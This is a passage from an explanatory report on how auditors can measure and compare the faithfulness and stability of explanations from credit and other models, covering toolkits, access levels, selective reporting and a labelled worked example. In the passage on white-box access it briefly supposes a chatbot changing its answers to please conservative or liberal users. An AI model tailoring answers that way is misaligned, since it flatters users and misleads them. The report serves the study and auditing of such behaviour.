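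Quantus contains more than 30 metrics. The FDA researchers' journal article lists six groups: faithfulness, robustness (another name for stability), localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. Randomization metrics test whether an explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights. Axiomatic metrics test whether it satisfies a mathematical rule, such as that the attributions must add up to the output.

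OpenXAI has fewer metrics but also supplies datasets and trained models, so researchers can compare explanation methods under the same conditions. These datasets and models are less helpful to an auditor, who has to test the company's own model on the company's data.

Both toolkits leave the user to choose the metric, the baseline and the number of trials. Two auditors who make the same choices should get nearly the same number, but Elangovan and Ting note that results from Quantus are highly sensitive to such choices. The default settings are not always suitable, as Nishankar and colleagues found when a faithfulness metric produced little but noise.

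Even a single property can have several metrics. According to *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), researchers disagree about how to calculate stability. The paper examines two related metrics, average sensitivity and maximum sensitivity. Suppose an auditor makes ten tiny changes to an applicant's file and measures how far each model's explanation moves:

| | Change in the explanation | Average | Maximum |
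|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 every time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.02 nine times, 0.50 once | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Model B is more stable on average, but Model A is more stable in the worst case. Either metric could be right, depending on whether the auditor cares more about typical applicants or rare failures. MetaQuantus, a related tool, tests the metrics and can help users choose between them, but it cannot show which of those concerns matters more.

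### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What the auditor needs | Result | Models covered | Evidence so far | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld's four measures | The model's predictions and a set of rules | A performance gap, two counts and a stability score | Any model that rules can describe | Similar counts predicted people's mistakes for trees, but not clearly for other models | The counts depend on how someone writes the rules |
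| Rank-based score of Babaei, Giudici and Raffinetti | Predictions with and without each feature | 0 to 1 for each feature | Any model that can rank cases | Tests on a linear regression and a neural network | It measures dependence on a feature, not understanding |
| Degree of explainability, by Sovrano and Vitali | Text and a list of aspects to explain | 0 upwards, with no maximum | Any model that someone has described in words | Quiz results from two experiments | It ignores the model and whether the text is true |
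| Scorecard by Lago and colleagues | The model, test images with known answers, and doctors | Separate results for four criteria | CNNs with heatmaps, so far | Two explanation methods on one network, without a test of usefulness | A plausibility filter could hide a flawed model |
| Quantus and OpenXAI | A model, data and explanations | One number per metric, on different scales | Depends on the metric | Researchers use them widely, but the results vary with the settings | The user still chooses the metric and settings |

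### One combined score or several separate ones?

A single score is attractive because many audits end in a single decision, such as what price an insurer sets or which system a hospital buys. Some researchers have therefore tried to combine several properties. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes how to merge accuracy, robustness and explainability, all measured from rankings, into one compliance score.

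The difficulty is that the result depends on the weights. Suppose an auditor has somehow put three properties on the same scale for two lending models:

| | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Stability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Usefulness | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Combined score, equal weights** | **0.53** | **0.57** |
| **Combined score, half the weight on faithfulness** | **0.60** | **0.55** |

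The neural network wins with equal weights, but the boosted trees win if faithfulness counts for half. Sovrano and Vitali also had to choose weights, because their method produces a separate score for each type of question. They average these scores because one set of scores cannot be ranked against another. They acknowledge that "why" questions may matter most to users, but consider equal weights the only objective solution. Equal weights are still a choice, though, and give "who" and "where" questions the same importance as "why" for an applicant who has been refused.

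A combined score also allows a strength to make up for an unrelated weakness. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, LIME had an average rank of 14.5 out of 17 methods for stability on 2D images, but 6.7 for complexity. Averaging the two would make LIME look mediocre and hide that its explanations were fairly simple but unstable. An explanation that people find helpful but that does not reflect the model is more dangerous in an audit. A high score for usefulness should not make up for that, because it may only mean that the explanation misleads people more effectively.

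Companies could game a combined score by improving whichever parts are easiest to improve. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes an industry-wide score for "explainability debt", leaves open whether an organisation could improve its score without improving how it governs its models. The easiest way to raise the degree of explainability might be to add more web pages.

Separate scores reveal these weaknesses, but they don't always show which model is more interpretable overall. If one model scores higher on faithfulness and the other on stability, an auditor can only report that difference. A company may also advertise its best score and leave out the others, so separate scores are useful only if every company has to publish all of them.

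An auditor who has to choose could set a minimum for each property and compare only the models that meet every minimum. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) recommends that, if weights are still necessary, providers declare and justify them in a standard format. An insurer that disagreed with the weights could then recalculate the result with its own.

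## How could an auditor compare two different models in practice?

An auditor can compare two models from different families by choosing the question, data and settings before seeing any results, then running the same test on both. Query access is enough for most of this work. The comparison is much less useful if each company picks its own explanation method, because each can pick the one that makes its model look best.

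### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. For comparing explanations, they allow the following:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | LIME, Kernel SHAP and masking tests on any model |
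| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations | Deletion scores for a model that normally returns only "yes" or "no" |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Gradient methods, attention maps, Tree SHAP and the extra training for the single-deletion score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Retraining the model to see whether a result repeats, and finding out which explanation methods the company tried |

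Labels for levels of access, such as "grey-box", are not standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts the ability to fine-tune a model as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as a higher level of access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a business with grey-box access can see the logs and prompts of a model it uses but not the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see.

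Outside auditors usually have little access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical investigator with black-box access as an external regulator. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever receive internals or training data, and what they do receive depends on the developer.

### Should auditors insist on white-box access?

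Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need black-box access at a minimum and often don't need access to the whole development process. With black-box access, an auditor can query a model without seeing the company's code or data, and at relatively low cost. The auditor can also repeat the same queries after a lender replaces its logistic regression with boosted trees. The results are direct evidence of how the system behaves, whereas a skewed training set does not prove that a model's decisions are skewed. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

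Casper and colleagues reply that queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries only let the auditor collect examples, but access to the model's activations also lets the auditor test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from them. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers in this way, although a better classifier might still succeed.

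White-box access helps less with comparing model families than with examining a single model. Boosted trees have no useful gradients, because their output changes in steps, and a logistic regression has no attention maps. The tests used on both models therefore have to rely mostly on queries. The auditor still needs access to the internals to check the explanation method each company normally uses, such as Tree SHAP, which reads the branches of the trees. This fits the view in *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) that the level of access should match the scope of the audit.

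Companies object that white-box access could expose trade secrets, and people could also misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues suggest three protections. The company can run the auditor's code on its own servers without releasing the weights. It can let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. The law can also bind auditors to confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as it does in finance. Remote access still needs careful design, because some outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

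An auditor can recover a simple model completely through queries alone. If the first lender's five-feature linear score returns exact points, the auditor can calculate all five weights and the constant from six well-chosen queries. Withholding the weights of such a model therefore protects very little if the auditor can query it.

A lender can also prove how it calculated an explanation without revealing its model. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a scheme in which the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which prevents it from secretly swapping models. With each decision, the lender supplies a LIME explanation and a proof that the decision and the explanation both came from those weights and the published settings. The proof shows that the lender ran LIME as stated, but not that LIME was a good choice. LIME was barely better than chance on the complex lending models that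 Blattner and Spiess tested.

### Why it matters who chooses

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that after-the-fact explanations cannot settle a dispute when an interested party supplies them. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants good explanations as much as the doctors who use it, but a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot challenge.

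The bank doesn't have to lie. It can choose among several reasonable explanation methods, settings and sets of reference data, and it also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this gives it:

- On a German credit dataset, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, and the bank could report whichever it liked.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted tree model on the same data also worked for a logistic regression.
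- On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- On a breast cancer dataset, many changes to a single feature would reverse the linear regression's prediction, but no such change reversed the random forest's.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so an examiner cannot prove that the bank picked the wrong one. The examiner can check that an explanation fits the model's behaviour, but only by querying the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example for discrimination.

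Selective reporting makes the problem worse. If a test wrongly passes a useless explanation 5% of the time, a lender that tries 20 independent combinations of method and settings has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass, even if all the explanations are useless.

### Does a fixed procedure solve the problem?

If a regulator fixes the explanation method, settings and reference data, the lender can choose only the model. It could still pick the model with the most flattering explanations from several that are equally accurate. It would then have to use that model for its real decisions, which limits abuse but does not prevent it. A lender could also design its model so that the chosen method produces misleading explanations.

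A fixed procedure makes the results for two lenders comparable and stops either lender from trying different methods until one gives a more favourable result, though it doesn't produce the one true explanation. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against explanations a company offers in its own defence, and weaker against a test the auditor designs.

The advice to ignore explanations makes sense when an auditor is testing whether a model discriminates, but not when the law regulates the explanation itself. US lenders, for example, must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, so somebody has to test whether those reasons are accurate.

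Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) found a considerable reduction in experiments, although in theory its size depends heavily on the type of model and explanation. The paper leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future research, but an auditor can't assume that a lender's explanations are correct.

Bhattacharjee (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that an auditor who can only collect decisions and explanations from the provider may need an impractically large number of queries to check the explanations, especially for models with many features. If each explanation applies only to people very similar to one applicant, the auditor will rarely find two people to whom the same explanation applies. It is more practical to change the features an explanation names and see whether the decision changes, as Blattner and Spiess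 did.

Researchers have already designed audits in which the auditor sets the rules. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) addresses fairness results that can shift when the same model runs at a different numerical precision. The auditor, not the company, declares the acceptable settings before scoring and reports the lowest and highest results across all runs. A verdict counts as robust only if every run supports it. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the auditor of a credit model first states that gender should not affect its predictions, then shifts the model's internal representation of gender and checks whether the average effect on predicted risk stays below a threshold. Neither audit scores explanations, but an audit that does could use the same rules.

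### What recent audits and certification schemes measured

Some recent research audits have scored explanations, whereas certification schemes tend to check performance or documentation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, scored SHAP and LIME on three models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. Their Trust Score is the average of two measures. One is how little an explanation changes when they add noise to the input. The other is what they call fidelity:

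fidelity = 1 − (change in output after removing the top features / original output)

A high value is meant to show that the features matter to the model. But the formula gives 1 when removing the features changes nothing, so explanations that name irrelevant features score well. The last column below shows the score with the fidelity part reversed.

| Model and method | Change in output without the top 3 features | Change without the top 82 of 83 | Published Trust Score | Score with fidelity reversed |
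|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 14% | 24% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Random forest, LIME | 13% | 24% | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 38% | 38% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 38% | 38% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 16% | 27% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, LIME | 2% | 27% | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The neural network with LIME falls from second place to last, while XGBoost with SHAP rises from third to first. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute XGBoost's constant 38% to overconfidence in the model. A simpler explanation is that both methods found the few features XGBoost relied on, so removing the rest made no difference. The audit covered only 30 test cases, so even a corrected ranking would be uncertain.

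In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a language model writes explanations of credit decisions from a list of computed reasons, and a program audits them. The program checks that each explanation names only features on the list, says correctly whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and includes the most important one. The explanation in the paper's worked example, for an applicant with a predicted risk of 94%, failed the audit. These checks are easy to run and work for any family of lending model, but they don't test whether the list is faithful to the lending model.

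Certification schemes have different requirements. The Swiss scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe in *AI Assessment in Practice* has 29 objectives for transparency and accepts different evidence for different kinds of model. For a decision tree, a company can list the branches that led to the output. For a linear regression, it can name the features with the largest coefficients. The paper describes trials of the scheme's methods on systems that classify skin lesions and detect vehicles on construction sites, but it reports no scores for explanations.

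TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, concentrates on performance. Its auditors require a precise definition of where a system will be used, set minimum performance levels and test the system on independent samples (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*). An audit of explanations could also use independent samples.

Germany's MISSION KI quality standard lists explainability and interpretability under transparency, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The standard's test report shows how far a system complies with it (VDE, 2025). The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), published by Germany's information security agency (BSI), suggests methods for both technical tests and document reviews.

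A report can also present explanations without testing whether they are faithful to the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers a mock logistic regression for credit risk. The report ranks eight features by SHAP value, with loan amount first, but its explainability pages include no test of whether the ranking is faithful.

### A procedure for comparing two models

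1. **State the question and the rule for answering it.** Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Here the auditor could presume that the two models' explanations are equally faithful and decide in advance what evidence would overturn that.
2. **Fix the task and the data.** Both models should make the same kind of decision about the same cases. The auditor chooses the cases and keeps them secret until the test.
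3. **Choose the explanation methods.** Use one model-agnostic method on both models, with the same settings and comparison group, and also test each model's usual method. Record the exact version of each, in line with Elangovan and Ting's call for companies to name the method when they seek approval for medical AI.
4. **Choose at least two baselines**, and justify them before running the test.
5. **Try the score on a model with a known explanation**, such as a small linear score. This would have exposed the reversed fidelity formula.
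6. **Test the deployed models, then retrained versions.** Retraining shows how much a result depends on chance, but only the deployed model makes decisions about real applicants.
7. **Report every result**, including the failures, with its uncertainty and cost.

### Two lenders, with invented numbers

Suppose one lender uses a logistic regression and another uses boosted trees, both with the same 20 features. All the results below are invented. The auditor asks which lender is better at identifying the four features that led to each refusal, and starts by assuming they are equally good. The auditor drops this assumption only if one lender does better by more than the sampling error, with both baselines and in every training run.

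The auditor selects 500 applicants whom both models refuse and applies a shared method, Kernel SHAP, to both models. It compares each applicant with the average of all applicants, in log odds. The first lender's usual method compares an applicant's points with those of people who narrowly passed, as the US commentary allows. The second lender usually uses the original Tree SHAP.

For each applicant, the auditor replaces the four named features with baseline values and checks whether the model now approves. One baseline is the average approved applicant, and the other is the approved applicant most similar to the person refused. The auditor also tries all 4,845 possible sets of four features, to find out how often a random set and the best set would reverse the refusal. The score is

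(named features − random features) / (best features − random features)

With the shared method and the average approved applicant as the baseline, the deployed models give these results:

| Refusals reversed by changing | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| The four named features | 62% | 45% |
| Four random features | 12% | 5% |
| The best four features | 67% | 55% |
| **Score** | **0.91** | **0.80** |

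The gap of 17 points in the first row partly reflects the models, because even the best four features reverse fewer of the boosted trees' refusals. The score adjusts for this. The full results show the deployed models' scores, with the range over five retrained versions in brackets:

| Method | Baseline | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Average approved applicant | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
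| Shared | Most similar approved applicant | 0.78 (0.75–0.81) | 0.79 (0.73–0.84) |
| Usual | Average approved applicant | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) |
| Usual | Most similar approved applicant | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The choice of applicants adds an uncertainty of about 0.05 either way. Finding the best sets takes about 2.4 million predictions per baseline for each model, which is feasible for models this small. With the 652 features in the FinRegLab study, each applicant would have about 7.5 billion sets of four features, so the auditor would need an approximate search.

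An auditor can do most of this using only queries that return a risk score. Running Tree SHAP independently requires access to the trees, and retraining requires the lenders' data and code or their cooperation. An auditor without these would have to rely on the second lender's own lists of reasons and leave out the ranges.

The auditor can conclude from these results that, for these applicants, the first lender's usual method identifies the features behind a refusal better than the second lender's. It does better with both baselines and in every run, and the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

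These results do not show that a logistic regression is easier to explain than boosted trees. With the shared method, the logistic regression's lead disappears when the baseline changes. The first baseline also favours it. If Kernel SHAP had compared applicants with the average approved applicant too, the logistic regression would have scored exactly 1, because for a linear model the four largest SHAP values would then always identify the best four features to change.

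Much of the gap between the usual methods seems to come from the second lender's choice of explanation method, as in the wafer audit. Switching from Tree SHAP to the shared method raises that lender's score from 0.70 to 0.80 with one baseline and from 0.60 to 0.79 with the other. The auditor could therefore recommend that the second lender change its explanation method before it considers replacing the model, and then repeat the test on new applicants.
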